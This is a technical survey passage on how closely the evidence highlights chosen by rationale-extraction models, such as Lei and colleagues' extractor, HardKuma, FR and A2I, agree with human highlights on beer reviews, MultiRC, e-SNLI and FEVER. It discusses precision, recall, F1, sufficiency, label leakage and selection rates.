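These scores need a baseline because a two-label classifier with no information may still give its preferred label a probability of 0.5. A drop from 0.95 to 0.5 can therefore mean that the model has lost all the useful information. In an extreme case, WikiAttack annotators highlighted almost nothing in comments without attacks, but RoBERTa tends to predict "no attack" even from an empty text, so the empty highlights looked highly sufficient. Carton and colleagues therefore rescaled both scores by the model's confidence on an empty input. After rescaling,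 the comprehensiveness of the highlights was generally lower on the three single-text datasets, which include the movie reviews, than on MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI.

A further test by Carton and colleagues helps explain why. They deleted random words from the highlights and measured how the scores changed. For movie reviews, sufficiency fell slowly because the remaining highlights repeated the same opinion. Comprehensiveness fell quickly because a few opinion words left in the rest of the review were enough for the prediction. On MultiRC, sufficiency fell faster and comprehensiveness more slowly, which fits questions that can only be answered by reading several sentences together.

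A model can lose confidence and still answer correctly, so accuracy is easier to interpret. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) report accuracy for BERT, an older pretrained model, in *What to Learn, and How*. When they replaced the full text with the human highlights, accuracy rose from 68.1% to 73.9% on MultiRC, but fell from 90.2% to 89.4% on FEVER and from 89.7% to 73.9% on e-SNLI.

On MultiRC, using only the highlights improved BERT's accuracy overall but made some of its answers wrong. BERT answered about 26% of examples wrongly from the highlights, and it got 27% of those right from the full text. This implies that switching from the full text to the highlights changed about 7% of all answers from right to wrong and about 13% from wrong to right. BERT remained more accurate with the highlights than with the full text until the researchers had deleted roughly 40% of the highlighted tokens.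 Adding the same number of irrelevant tokens lowered accuracy much less.

On e-SNLI, a highlight can be enough for a person and still have low sufficiency because of the model. In one contradictory pair from the 2020 study, a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying" on it in the hypothesis. The annotator highlighted those two verbs, which are enough for a person to see the contradiction, but RoBERTa's sufficiency on them was 0.002.

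### Are highlights just unfamiliar input?

A good objection to these results is that a classifier trained on complete sentences may fail on two isolated verbs because the input is unlike its training data, even if the evidence is all there. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) raises this objection to explanation tests in general, most of which delete words or replace them with fixed values, and argues for test inputs that resemble the training data.

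In the 2021 study, Carton and colleagues checked the reply by training BERT on both full texts and human highlights. The model was then much more accurate on the highlights than on full texts for MultiRC and e-SNLI, and slightly more accurate for FEVER. On e-SNLI, its accuracy on the highlights was close to 100%, so the earlier drop had disappeared.

However, only neutral pairs in e-SNLI can have no highlights in the premise, so a model trained on highlights can learn that an empty premise means "neutral" without understanding either sentence. Carton and colleagues think this label leakage probably explains the near-perfect score. They suggest that testing with a model trained only on full text underestimates how useful the highlights are, and that testing with a model trained on highlights overestimates it.

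Whether highlights are enough also depends on the model, so it makes little sense to call them sufficient without naming it. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) compared four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters on six datasets, including e-SNLI, SST and HateXplain. They subtracted each model's confidence on the highlights from its confidence on the full text. The difference was positive overall for BERT, which means it relied on words outside the highlights, but negative overall for the newer ModernBERT, which was more confident on the highlights alone. On e-SNLI, BERT's difference was far from those of the other three models. Deleting the unmarked words and masking them gave similar scores, so the method of removal does not explain why the models differ.

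Kamp and colleagues also found that, on HateXplain, all four models came closer to their full-text confidence when given every word that any annotator had marked than when given only the words that all had marked. The larger set would have some advantage because it contains more text. Still, words that only one person marked evidently carry information about the label, and a majority vote discards them.

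### What this means for an extractor

A select-then-predict model offers a fairer test than an ordinary classifier because its predictor is trained on partial text. In 2021, Carton and colleagues trained one without human highlights, using BERT for both the extractor and the predictor. They then gave the predictor the human highlights instead of the extractor's selection. Because the predictor was trained without human highlights, it could not have learned the e-SNLI leak from them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

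| Dataset | BERT, full text | BERT, human highlights | Select-then-predict, own selection | Select-then-predict, human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 73.9 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 89.4 | 88.3 | 88.7 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 73.9 | 88.9 | 85.0 |

On e-SNLI, the predictor reached 85.0% on human highlights, 11 points more than the BERT classifier. Unfamiliar input therefore probably accounts for much of the original drop, although the two models differ in other ways. The predictor still did about four points better on the text the extractor selected. When human highlights predict the label less well than other text, training pushes the extractor towards the other text. The strength of that push depends on the length penalty, since the extractor here selected about two and a half times as much text as people had marked.

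The inference does not hold for MultiRC, where the human highlights would have raised the model's accuracy by four points and contain less text than the extractor selected. If accuracy is a good guide to the training loss, the human highlights would have had a lower loss than the extractor's selection, but the extractor failed to find them. Disagreement on MultiRC must then have another cause, such as training that got stuck on a poor selection.

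## Results on beer reviews

Beer reviews were the first dataset on which unsupervised extractors appeared to agree closely with people. Lei and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three aspects (appearance, smell and palate, which is how the beer feels in the mouth). On the 994 annotated reviews, they measured precision, the percentage of selected words that fell in sentences about the right aspect. Bastings and colleagues later repeated the test with their own version of that model and with their HardKuma model. The table gives the precision of each model. Every model selected 7% of the text for smell and palate. For appearance, Lei and colleagues' recurrent model selected 14% and the others 13%.

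| Model | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (SVM) | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Lei and colleagues, independent draws | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Lei and colleagues, recurrent | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| Reimplementation by Bastings and colleagues | 94.8 | 95.1 | 80.5 |
| HardKuma | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

Words picked at random would be right about 18%, 16% and 12% of the time on the three aspects, so the linear classifier is only a little better than chance on smell. The extractors are far above chance. Both teams chose the final models with the lowest loss on reviews without highlights, so the highlights didn't influence that choice either. The reimplementation came within two points of the original on every aspect, which shows that the 2016 result didn't depend on one team's code.

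Two features of the data help to explain such high figures: how Lei and colleagues chose the training reviews, and what the highlights mark.

### Training reviews with weaker correlations

Because a beer's ratings tend to rise and fall together, praise for the taste also helps to predict the smell rating. An extractor trained on such reviews could select the sentence about taste, predict the smell rating well, and still miss the text that people highlighted as evidence about smell. In the full data, taste and the overall score have the highest correlation, at 79.1%.

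To weaken this shortcut, Lei and colleagues fitted a linear regression for each aspect that predicts its rating from the other four. They selected the reviews whose actual rating differed most from the prediction, adding more until the correlation between aspect ratings in the selected set began to rise sharply. For each aspect, they selected between 5% and 6% of the reviews.

The procedure uses only ratings, so the extractor still counts as unsupervised here. But it helps the extractor a good deal by removing many of the reviews in which the wrong sentence would have predicted the rating just as well. It failed for taste, which still had a correlation of more than 50% with the overall score, and Lei and colleagues left that aspect out. The published results therefore cover the three aspects that were easiest to separate.

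Lei and colleagues did not report precision for an extractor trained on the full, correlated data. Later work mostly used their subsets, so the high scores don't measure how well an extractor trained on ordinary beer reviews would do.

Extractors can still select sentences about the wrong aspect when trained on the decorrelated reviews. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, retrained the basic design and tracked which sentences it selected. When the target was smell or palate, it selected comments about the beer overall in more than 20% of reviews during the first seven passes through the training data. When the target was palate, it also selected smell sentences in more than 20% of reviews during the first six passes.

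### Highlights that mark a topic

Because the highlights mark whole sentences by topic, an extractor can score well without selecting any opinion. One review contains "the smell was ever so hoppy", and selecting only "the smell was" would give a precision of 100%. Many reviewers begin each part with a label such as "smell:" or "s -", which makes the right sentence easy to find.

Topic words alone don't predict a rating, so training should push the extractor towards opinion words as well. The examples that Lei and colleagues print include phrases like "the hop smell was excellent and enticing". But precision against these highlights doesn't measure how many of the selected words express an opinion. A precision of 95% means that 95% of the selected words were about smell, which is a weaker result than 95% agreement about why the reviewer gave the rating.

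The same highlights are strict about recall, so precision-only reporting uses the lenient half of the comparison and leaves out the strict half.

Sometimes the highlighted sentence is also poor evidence for the rating. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a review with a positive smell rating whose comments on smell are "light citrus and hops" and "not a very strong aroma". Its extractor selected more enthusiastic text about something else. The overlap score counts this as an error, which is correct if the task is to find the smell sentence, but the selected text is a reasonable guess at what predicts a high rating.

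### What high precision hides

Neither Lei and colleagues nor Bastings and colleagues reported recall, but it is possible to estimate it. For smell, the recurrent model selected 7% of the text. In a review of 144.9 words, the average for the full dataset, that is about 10.1 words, of which 95.1%, or 9.6, were in the highlights. According to Yu and colleagues, the average smell highlight is 18.4 tokens long. This gives

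recall ≈ 9.6 / 18.4 = 52%

F1 ≈ 2 · 9.6 / (10.1 + 18.4) = 68%

This calculation is an illustration that combines averages from two papers, not a measured result. It probably overestimates recall and F1, because the annotated reviews are shorter than the rest, averaging 126.8 tokens in the data of Yu and colleagues. At that length, the model would have selected only 8.9 words, and recall would fall to 46% and F1 to 62%. A model can therefore have a precision of 95% and still miss more than half of the highlighted text.

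The next table repeats the estimate for all three aspects, using the shorter length and highlights that average 22.6 tokens for appearance, 18.4 for smell and 13.4 for palate.

| Model | Appearance: recall, F1 | Smell: recall, F1 | Palate: recall, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 59%, 68% | 43%, 58% | 43%, 52% |
| Lei and colleagues, recurrent | 76%, 85% | 46%, 62% | 53%, 64% |
| HardKuma | 72%, 83% | 47%, 63% | 59%, 72% |

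On smell, the extractors lead attention by about seven or eight points of precision but only four or five points of F1, because all three models select too little text to reach a high F1. At this selection rate, even a model that never chose a wrong word would have an F1 of only about 65%. On appearance, HardKuma has higher precision than the older model but lower estimated F1, because it selected 13% of the text and the older model selected 14%. The published rates are whole percentages, so rounding alone could explain HardKuma's lower F1.

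### F1 scores since 2021

Later papers report recall and F1 as well as precision. They also turn the task into classification: ratings of at least 0.6 on the 0–1 scale count as positive and ratings of at most 0.4 as negative. They call the basic design of Lei and colleagues RNP and use it as a baseline for three newer methods, all of which try to stop the predictor from adapting to poor selections:

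- **A2R**, by Yu and colleagues, adds a second predictor that reads the whole text through attention weights, and trains the two predictors to agree.
- **FR**, by Liu and colleagues in 2022, makes the extractor and predictor share the network that reads the text.
- **A2I**, which Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, add to either RNP or FR, trains another extractor to find text that makes the predictor give the wrong label. The predictor then learns to treat that text as uninformative.

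The table gives percentages in the order appearance / smell / palate. All rows use the decorrelated subsets. The "unbalanced" training sets have about 61,000 to 70,000 reviews per aspect, and the "balanced" sets have about 27,000 to 34,000, half of them negative.

| Paper and model | Selected | Accuracy | Token F1 | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues: RNP | Not given | 85.7 / 84.2 / 83.8 | 72.8 / 65.9 / 51.0 | Unbalanced |
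| Yu and colleagues: HardKuma | Not given | 86.0 / 85.7 / 84.4 | 71.5 / 68.1 / 46.7 | Unbalanced |
| Yu and colleagues: A2R | Not given | 86.3 / 84.9 / 84.0 | 72.9 / 70.0 / 58.0 | Unbalanced |
| Liu and colleagues, 2022: RNP | 18.7 / 15.1 / 13.4 | 84.0 / 85.2 / 90.0 | 72.3 / 58.1 / 65.5 | Balanced |
| Liu and colleagues, 2022: A2R | 18.4 / 15.4 / 12.4 | 83.9 / 86.3 / 81.2 | 72.5 / 63.2 / 57.4 | Balanced |
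| Liu and colleagues, 2022: FR | 18.4 / 15.0 / 12.1 | 87.2 / 88.6 / 89.7 | 82.8 / 73.4 / 67.0 | Balanced |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025: RNP | 19.8 / 20.7 / 20.1 | 86.3 / 84.5 / 82.6 | 72.1 / 49.8 / 58.8 | Balanced |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025: FR | 19.7 / 20.5 / 19.8 | 87.7 / 90.5 / 86.0 | 80.2 / 69.4 / 51.7 | Balanced |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025: FR with A2I | 19.8 / 19.4 / 19.2 | 88.7 / 89.7 / 86.0 | 82.7 / 71.2 / 53.7 | Balanced |

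Every model here scores far above the F1 from selecting the whole review, which would be about 31% for appearance, 27% for smell and 22% for palate. The model with the best appearance score, 82.8%, found more than four in five of the highlighted words, and more than four in five of the words it selected were in the right sentences.

Appearance is probably the easiest aspect because the first sentence of a review is usually about it. Yu and colleagues saw no sign that RNP got stuck on the wrong sentences for appearance, and A2R scored only 0.1 points higher than RNP. On palate, where RNP did get stuck, A2R scored seven points higher.

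Accuracy is a poor predictor of agreement with human highlights. In the palate results of Yu and colleagues, the accuracies of RNP, HardKuma and A2R lie within 0.6 points, while their F1 scores range from 46.7% to 58.0%. HardKuma has the highest accuracy and the lowest F1. In 2022, RNP had slightly higher palate accuracy than FR but a slightly lower F1.

### The effect of the selection rate

HardKuma's precision on palate was 45.4%, far below the 89.8% that Bastings and colleagues published, and its recall was 73.0%. Given the average highlight length, these figures imply that it selected roughly 21 or 22 tokens per review, about 17% of the text instead of 7%. That is more than the average palate highlight contains, so the low precision was partly unavoidable.

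Liu and colleagues varied the target rate in 2025. The table shows the F1 of FR with A2I at three target rates. The number in brackets is approximately the highest F1 any model could reach by selecting as much text as FR with A2I actually did, given how much text people highlighted.

| Aspect (share highlighted) | About 10% selected | About 20% selected | About 30% selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance (18.5%) | 57.7 (76) | 82.7 (97) | 74.6 (78) |
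| Smell (15.6%) | 66.9 (78) | 71.2 (89) | 55.1 (67) |
| Palate (12.4%) | 62.6 (88) | 53.7 (78) | 44.2 (60) |

For each aspect, agreement is highest at the target rate closest to the length of the human highlights. On appearance, the 30% model found 95.3% of the highlighted text, and it fell short almost entirely because it had to select more text than people marked.

A mismatch in length doesn't explain all of the disagreement, however. For smell, RNP had a precision of 81.3% and a recall of 52.4% when it selected 10.0% of the text. A version that selected 20.7% had a precision of 43.6% and a recall of 58.1%. The second model selected more than twice as much text, but the correctly selected part grew only from about 8% of the review to about 9%. Almost all the additional text was outside the smell highlights, even though the second model left more than 40% of the highlighted text unselected.

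Human highlights can also influence a model that never trains on them, through the choice of selection rate. In 2022, Liu and colleagues set the rate close to the average share of text that people highlighted. FR scored 67.0% on palate in that setup, but 51.7% in the 2025 paper, where it selected 19.8% of the text. Someone without any highlights would not know which rate to choose, so the 2022 scores are for an extractor set up with information about how much people typically highlight.

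### Comparisons that are not like for like

The scores depend a lot on the set-up. For example, RNP's F1 on smell is 65.9% in Yu and colleagues' results, 58.1% in the 2022 paper, and 63.7%, 49.8% or 52.0% in the 2025 paper, depending on the selection rate. That range is larger than most of the improvements over RNP reported for newer methods.

In both papers by Liu and colleagues, F1 is the harmonic mean of the printed precision and recall. The A2R results don't fit that formula. On appearance, A2R's precision of 84.7% and recall of 71.2% would give an F1 of 77.4%, but Yu and colleagues report 72.9%, which suggests that they calculated F1 for each review and averaged the results. Liu and colleagues' formula would also raise A2R's F1 to 75.1% on smell, ahead of FR's 73.4%, and to 62.5% on palate.

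In the original experiments, A2R and the RNP baseline both selected whole sentences, which suits highlights that consist of whole sentences. If a model selects one sentence per review, its precision on that review is normally either 0 or 100%, so A2R's average of 64.2% on palate would mean that it chose a sentence about the wrong aspect in roughly a third of reviews. In 2022, Liu and colleagues changed A2R to select individual tokens. This modified version did much worse on smell, at 63.2%, and FR's ten-point lead on that aspect is over this version.

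Yu and colleagues tested on all 994 annotated reviews. Liu and colleagues tested on 936 for appearance (13 of them negative), 877 for smell (29 negative) and 805 for palate (20 negative), and trained on about half as many reviews as Yu and colleagues did. With so few negative reviews, their overlap scores barely measure how well the extractors find the evidence for a bad rating.

This imbalance also makes the accuracies hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues report accuracy "on the test set". If that means the annotated reviews, a model that always answered "positive" would be right 97% to 99% of the time and would beat every model in the table. On their validation reviews, that model would be right about 75% to 77% of the time.

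In 2022, Liu and colleagues also tried deeper networks on smell. FR's lead over RNP in F1 shrank as both models gained layers, from 15 points with one layer (73.4% to 58.1%) to 11 with three and under four with five (74.7% to 71.0%). RNP's F1 on smell also varied with the learning rates, and it was highest when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the extractor's.

**Random variation.** Yu and colleagues give standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.8 points for A2R's F1, but none for the models they compare it with. In 2025, Liu and colleagues used a single random seed for all their text experiments, and they argue that consistent gains over many settings rule out luck. Adding A2I did raise F1 in all nine beer settings for RNP and all nine for FR, which is decent evidence that it helps on the whole. Individual gains could still be due to chance, and some are small, such as the rise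 from 58.8% to 59.7% for RNP on palate.

These differences also make it hard to tell how much progress there has been since 2016. The original model's estimated F1 on appearance was 85%, or 83% if people highlighted 18.5% of the text, as Liu and colleagues report. Both figures are about level with the best later scores. The RNP baselines are much weaker. The 2025 version had a precision of 69.3% on appearance, compared with 96.3% for the original, even though it selected less of the text (10.1% against 14%), which usually makes high precision easier to reach.

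Several changes could be responsible. The original model was trained on exact ratings instead of two classes, used more reviews and had a different kind of network. None of these papers tests the changes one at a time. But part of newer methods' improvement over RNP may recover agreement that the 2016 model already had.

### Pretrained language models

The models described so far use small recurrent networks that learn the task almost from scratch. In the 2025 comparison by Liu and colleagues, BERT did much worse than such networks at selecting evidence, even though it had already learned a great deal about English. The table gives F1 in percent with about 10% of the text selected.

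| Model | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP with BERT | 20.0 | 27.6 | 22.8 |
| A2R with BERT | 25.9 | 29.8 | 25.4 |
| CR with BERT | 28.0 | 39.0 | 26.5 |
| FR with BERT | 26.4 | 34.8 | 30.9 |
| FR and A2I with BERT | 33.6 | 40.5 | 33.3 |
| FR and A2I with a recurrent network | 57.7 | 66.9 | 62.6 |

Replacing the recurrent network with BERT lowered the scores of FR and A2I by 24 to 29 points. The target selection rate was the same and precision also fell, from 85.7% to 55.4% on smell, so short selections cannot explain the drop. RNP with BERT scored about 11 points below the score for selecting the whole review on appearance, and less than a point above it on smell and palate. A more capable network alone evidently doesn't bring the selection closer to the highlights. One plausible reason is that it can predict the rating from a wider range of text.

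The first three rows come from the 2023 paper that introduced CR, a method based on causal reasoning, and appear to use a different F1 formula from the other rows. CR's reported precision and recall on smell, 60.3% and 35.4%, would give an F1 of 44.6% under the formula used for FR and A2I. That is higher than the 40.5% in the row for FR and A2I, so the ranking on smell depends on the formula.

Liu and colleagues also compared their extractors with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model with eight billion parameters. They describe the results as comparable, with their own method sometimes ahead. The language model has an advantage on this dataset because a user can ask it for the text about smell, which is the text that annotators highlighted, whereas the extractor has to learn from ratings alone that smell is the relevant topic. However, Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024 and was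 small even then, so matching it does not imply that these extractors would match current language models.

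## Results on MultiRC and e-SNLI

Unsupervised extractors agree with people much less on MultiRC and e-SNLI than on beer reviews. On MultiRC, none of the extractors described below clearly beats selecting the whole passage. A beer review usually has a sentence about smell, and that sentence alone is a good guide to the smell rating. In contrast, a MultiRC label indicates whether a passage makes a candidate answer true, and an e-SNLI label indicates whether a premise entails a hypothesis, so which words matter in one text depends on the other.

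### The ERASER baseline

DeYoung and colleagues rebuilt the 2016 model of Lei and colleagues for their benchmark. The extractor and the predictor each have their own copy of BERT, with a recurrent network on top. As in the original model, REINFORCE-style sampling trains the two parts together. On MultiRC, the input is the passage followed by the question and the candidate answer.

The weights are 0.01 on the number of selected tokens and 0.02 on switches, the same ratio as in 2016. Training lasted at most 20 passes through the data and changed only the top two layers of BERT. DeYoung and colleagues kept the version with the best validation score on the task, so they did not use human highlights to choose the unsupervised model.

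They also trained a version with an extra loss term for predicting the human highlights, and a pipeline that first trains an extractor on highlights and then a separate predictor. The table includes FEVER, the fact-checking dataset, because its results help explain those on MultiRC. For FEVER, the first two models use GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, because running them with BERT on the larger datasets took too much computation.

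| Dataset and model | Task F1 | Token F1 | IOU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, unsupervised | 0.903 | 0.379 | 0.261 |
| e-SNLI, with highlights | 0.917 | 0.692 | 0.693 |
| e-SNLI, pipeline with highlights | 0.733 | 0.701 | 0.704 |
| MultiRC, unsupervised | 0.648 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MultiRC, with highlights | 0.655 | 0.456 | 0.271 |
| MultiRC, pipeline with highlights | 0.633 | 0.412 | 0.416 |
| FEVER, unsupervised | 0.718 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
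| FEVER, with highlights | 0.719 | 0.234 | 0.218 |
| FEVER, pipeline with highlights | 0.877 | 0.812 | 0.835 |

Training the same model with highlights raised token F1 by 23 to 46 points but the task score by at most 1.4 points. If selecting the human evidence improves predictions so little, task labels provide little training signal for selecting it. Of the three e-SNLI models, the pipeline had the highest overlap with human highlights and by far the lowest task score.

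The unsupervised version scored 0.000 on both overlap measures on five of ERASER's seven datasets, including MultiRC and FEVER. The exceptions were e-SNLI and movie reviews.

### Partial agreement on e-SNLI

The token F1 of 0.379 on e-SNLI is slightly below the score of about 0.41 from selecting every token, or somewhat above that score if the lower estimate of 0.31 is right. It is far below the 0.799 that individual annotators score against the majority.

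Still, the extractor can't have selected everything, because whole-sentence spans would almost never match e-SNLI's one- or two-word highlights, and IOU F1 would be close to 0. Its IOU F1 of 0.261 means it found a fair number of these short highlights. DeYoung and colleagues don't report how much text it selected. If it selected about as much as people marked, random choice would give a token F1 of 0.26, and the extractor's 0.379 would be a modest but real improvement.

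The penalty on switches may lower the score. With the switch weight at twice the length weight, an isolated word adds five units to the total penalty (one for the word and four for its two switches), while a three-word phrase adds only seven. Each neighbouring word therefore adds only one unit, but people often highlighted a single word. A three-word selection around a one-word highlight has an IOU of 0.33, which is too low to count as a match.

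### The effect of e-SNLI's marking rules

A predictor that sees only the selected words needs part of the premise to recognise a neutral pair, but annotators could not highlight any of the premise in such pairs. In the earlier pair about the shirtless man, suppose the extractor selects the highlighted words "running on the sidewalk" and also "man wearing white shorts" from the premise. The four premise words count as errors, and token F1 falls from 1 to 0.67.

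By a rough calculation, the rule might take 11 to 17 points off the best achievable F1. Suppose an extractor matches the highlights perfectly on entailment and contradiction, and on neutral pairs selects every marked word plus an equal number from the premise. If a third of the pairs are neutral, its average F1 is (1 + 1 + 0.67)/3, or 0.89. If the scorer treats premise and hypothesis as separate texts, each neutral premise scores 0 and the average is 5/6, or 0.83. The rule therefore can't explain most of the gap between 0.379 and 1, and the version trained with highlights scored 0.692 under the same rule.

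An extractor can avoid the loss by predicting the label first. If it classifies a pair as neutral and selects nothing from the premise, it matches the annotators. But the empty premise then reveals the label, which is the leak that Carton and colleagues found in the human highlights. An extractor that agrees perfectly with people on neutral pairs could therefore be encoding the label for the predictor.

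The rules for entailment create a smaller problem, because marking the hypothesis was optional. Suppose the premise describes a man playing a guitar and the hypothesis describes a man playing an instrument. One annotator might mark only "guitar" and another might mark both "guitar" and "instrument", and both would be following the instructions. An extractor that selects both words has a token F1 of 0.67 against the first annotator and 1 against the second.

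### Which words a full-text classifier relies on

DeYoung and colleagues also scored the tokens of a BERT-based classifier that reads the full text. These scores help show whether the words that matter to a classifier are the ones people marked, although the classifier isn't a select-then-predict model. One of the scoring methods, LIME, runs the classifier on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the changes in its output. The table gives AUPRC.

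| Token scores | MultiRC | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.244 | 0.395 |
| Gradient | 0.224 | 0.416 |
| LIME | 0.208 | 0.513 |
| Random | 0.186 | 0.357 |

On e-SNLI, LIME agreed best with the human highlights. It was also best at finding the words the classifier relied on. Deleting LIME's top-scoring words lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.437 on average, compared with 0.105 for attention. The words the classifier relied on evidently overlap somewhat with those people marked.

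LIME was again the best method on MultiRC at finding the words that the classifier depended on. Removing its top-scoring words lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.213 on average, compared with 0.036 for attention. But LIME's agreement with the human highlights was the lowest of the three methods and barely above random. When the classifier was given only LIME's top-scoring words, its confidence rose slightly, so a small set of words was enough for its predictions, and most of them were not in the human highlights. An extractor trained to support the same predictions could easily select similar words.

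### Collapse on MultiRC

DeYoung and colleagues attribute the 0.000 on MultiRC to REINFORCE-style training, which they say degenerated, meaning that the extractor and the predictor settled on an uninformative selection. The unsupervised model's task F1 was still 0.648, close to the 0.655 of the classifier that read the full text and well above the 0.363 from always giving the more common answer.

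The predictor must have learned from something other than the evidence, perhaps unmarked words in the passage, or the wording of the question and the candidate answer if the mask left those visible. Reading the whole passage would have added less than one point.

The evidence is still useful. Carton and colleagues showed that BERT answered about six points more accurately from the human highlights than from the full passage. But the highlighted sentences are hard for a model to find without being trained on them, and training puts little pressure on a model to find them if it already does about as well as a full-text classifier.

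### Choosing a sentence by its loss

Glockner and colleagues dispensed with both REINFORCE and the separate extractor. Their model splits the passage into sentences. BERT then answers the question from each sentence on its own, and once more from the question and candidate answer with no sentence at all. Each attempt j produces a score for every label. Let cⱼ be the highest of these scores and Lⱼ the loss, which is low if the attempt favoured the correct label. Training minimises a weighted sum of the losses:

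total loss = Σⱼ wⱼLⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(cⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(cₖ/τ)

The weights always add up to one, so the model can't avoid the loss by lowering all its scores. The loss is lowest when sentences that lead to the right answer have high scores and the rest have low scores. The constant τ sets how sharply the weights favour the top sentence. If one sentence has a score of 2 and the others have 0, its loss counts about seven times as much as each of the others when τ is 1, and 55 times as much when τ is 0.5.

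At test time, the model outputs the answer predicted from the highest-scoring sentence, which serves as the rationale. BERT scores each sentence separately, so the model's selection can't encode information about the rest of the passage, as it can in Lei and colleagues' model.

A second version can also select pairs of sentences. The table gives task F1 and token F1 in percent, with standard deviations over three training runs that differ only in their random seed.

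| Model | MultiRC: task | MultiRC: token F1 | FEVER: task | FEVER: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full text | 67.3 ± 1.3 | – | 90.2 ± 0.4 | – |
| One sentence, unsupervised | 65.2 ± 3.5 | 20.9 ± 14.8 | 90.1 ± 0.8 | 73.7 ± 3.9 |
| Up to two sentences, unsupervised | 66.7 ± 2.7 | 27.7 ± 6.7 | 90.6 ± 0.2 | 77.5 ± 0.8 |
| One sentence, with highlights | 67.4 ± 0.4 | 45.0 ± 0.7 | 90.7 ± 0.7 | 85.1 ± 0.1 |
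| Up to two sentences, with highlights | 65.5 ± 3.6 | 49.0 ± 2.6 | 91.1 ± 0.5 | 84.6 ± 0.5 |

The unsupervised models come close to full-text BERT on MultiRC, but that is a low standard. Their accuracy is about 67%, compared with 57% for always giving the more common answer.

The large standard deviation for one sentence comes from a single failed run. In two of the three runs, 53.1% and 50.7% of the selected sentences were evidence, while in the third none were. If that run had a token F1 of 0, the other two averaged about 31, which is also what selecting the whole passage would score.

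F1 understates how well the two good runs found evidence. A MultiRC passage has about 15 sentences, two or three of which are evidence, so a random sentence would be evidence about 16% of the time. The sentences these runs selected were evidence three times as often. Their F1 is low partly because a one-sentence selection can't cover all the evidence, which limits recall.

The failed run did much worse than random choice, which suggests a systematic preference. It may have always chosen the option with no sentence. Glockner and colleagues suspect that an unlucky starting point can make the model settle on arbitrary features too early. The run still answered 61.3% of examples correctly.

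### Right answers without the evidence

Glockner and colleagues also counted how often the model both answered correctly and selected every evidence sentence. The version that could select two sentences did so in 0.1% of cases, and the one-sentence version necessarily never did. The two-sentence version selected only one sentence in 99.0% of cases, so its higher average F1 may reflect luckier runs more than any use of a second sentence. Glockner and colleagues partly blame the crude way the model combines two sentences, which keeps only the larger of BERT's two output values in each position.

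A looser measure counts the examples where the model answers correctly and selects at least one evidence sentence. The two-sentence version did both on 31.2% of examples. It answered 67.7% of examples correctly, so for more than half of its correct answers, the selection contained no evidence sentence.

Most of these cases involve wrong candidate answers. The best one-sentence model selected an evidence sentence 79.4% of the time when it correctly judged a candidate to be true, but only 36.2% of the time when it correctly judged one to be false. Training with highlights raised these figures to 86.5% and 80.3%.

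In one example, the question is what Mary was doing when Max saw a squirrel, and the candidate answer is "reading". The unsupervised model selected a sentence about Max and Mary going on adventures together and correctly answered "false". The model trained with highlights gave the same answer but selected the sentence in which Max sees the squirrel and chases it. Humans highlighted only the squirrel sentence, but either sentence is enough for the model to reject the candidate because neither mentions reading.

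Glockner and colleagues tested whether this behaviour came from their method or from the data by deleting all the evidence sentences and running full-text BERT on what remained. BERT still recognised 81.8% of the false candidates, but only 28.4% of the true ones. A model can thus predict "false" unless it finds support for a candidate. The overlap score nevertheless compares the model's selection with the same evidence sentences for every candidate.

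When the model does select sentences to support an answer, it seems to do so by matching words. The selected sentences tend to share words with the candidate answer, especially when the model answers "true". This leads to an error on a question that asks where Jenny and her friends fell asleep, with the candidate answer "in the water". The unsupervised model selected a sentence in which they went to the water and wrongly accepted the answer.

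Glockner and colleagues built a much simpler classifier to test how well word matching performs. It picks the sentence that shares the most words with the answer and the question, giving the question less weight, and then predicts using only the two counts of shared words. Its F1 was 63.5 on the validation data and 58.1 on the test data, where BERT's was 67.3.

Full-text BERT seems to have much the same limitation. Glockner and colleagues grouped the test examples by how many of three one-sentence models answered them correctly. Full-text BERT had an F1 of 93.3 on the 2,314 examples that all three got right, and 11.8 on the 641 that all three got wrong. If BERT were combining sentences, it should have solved many of the examples that the one-sentence models got wrong. The extractors probably missed the evidence on MultiRC mainly because the annotators marked the sentences a person needs to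 combine, and models of this generation mostly weren't combining them.

Training with highlights makes the model select more of the evidence, but the model may not use everything it selects. Glockner and colleagues examined cases in which the supervised two-sentence model had chosen the unsupervised model's sentence and one more. When the supervised model answered "true", the shared sentence alone led to the same answer 96.8% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the added sentence alone. In these cases, the added sentence may be there mainly to satisfy the highlight loss. When the model answered "false", the shared sentence alone led to the same answer 79.4% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the added one.

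### High agreement on FEVER

The same method does far better on FEVER. Trained without highlights, the one-sentence model had a token F1 of 73.7, only 11 points below the version trained with them, and its task score matched that of full-text BERT. The unsupervised model in ERASER had scored 0. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of the new method, because the older model used GloVe and was also much worse at the task.

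FEVER differs from MultiRC in two ways that favour an unsupervised extractor. In almost 99% of the training examples, a single sentence is enough to settle the label. DeYoung and colleagues also removed the claims with too little information to judge, so every remaining claim has a sentence that either supports or refutes it, and a model can't treat the absence of support as an answer, as it can on MultiRC. The sentence that people marked is therefore also the easiest one to predict the label from, and an extractor can learn to find it from labels alone.

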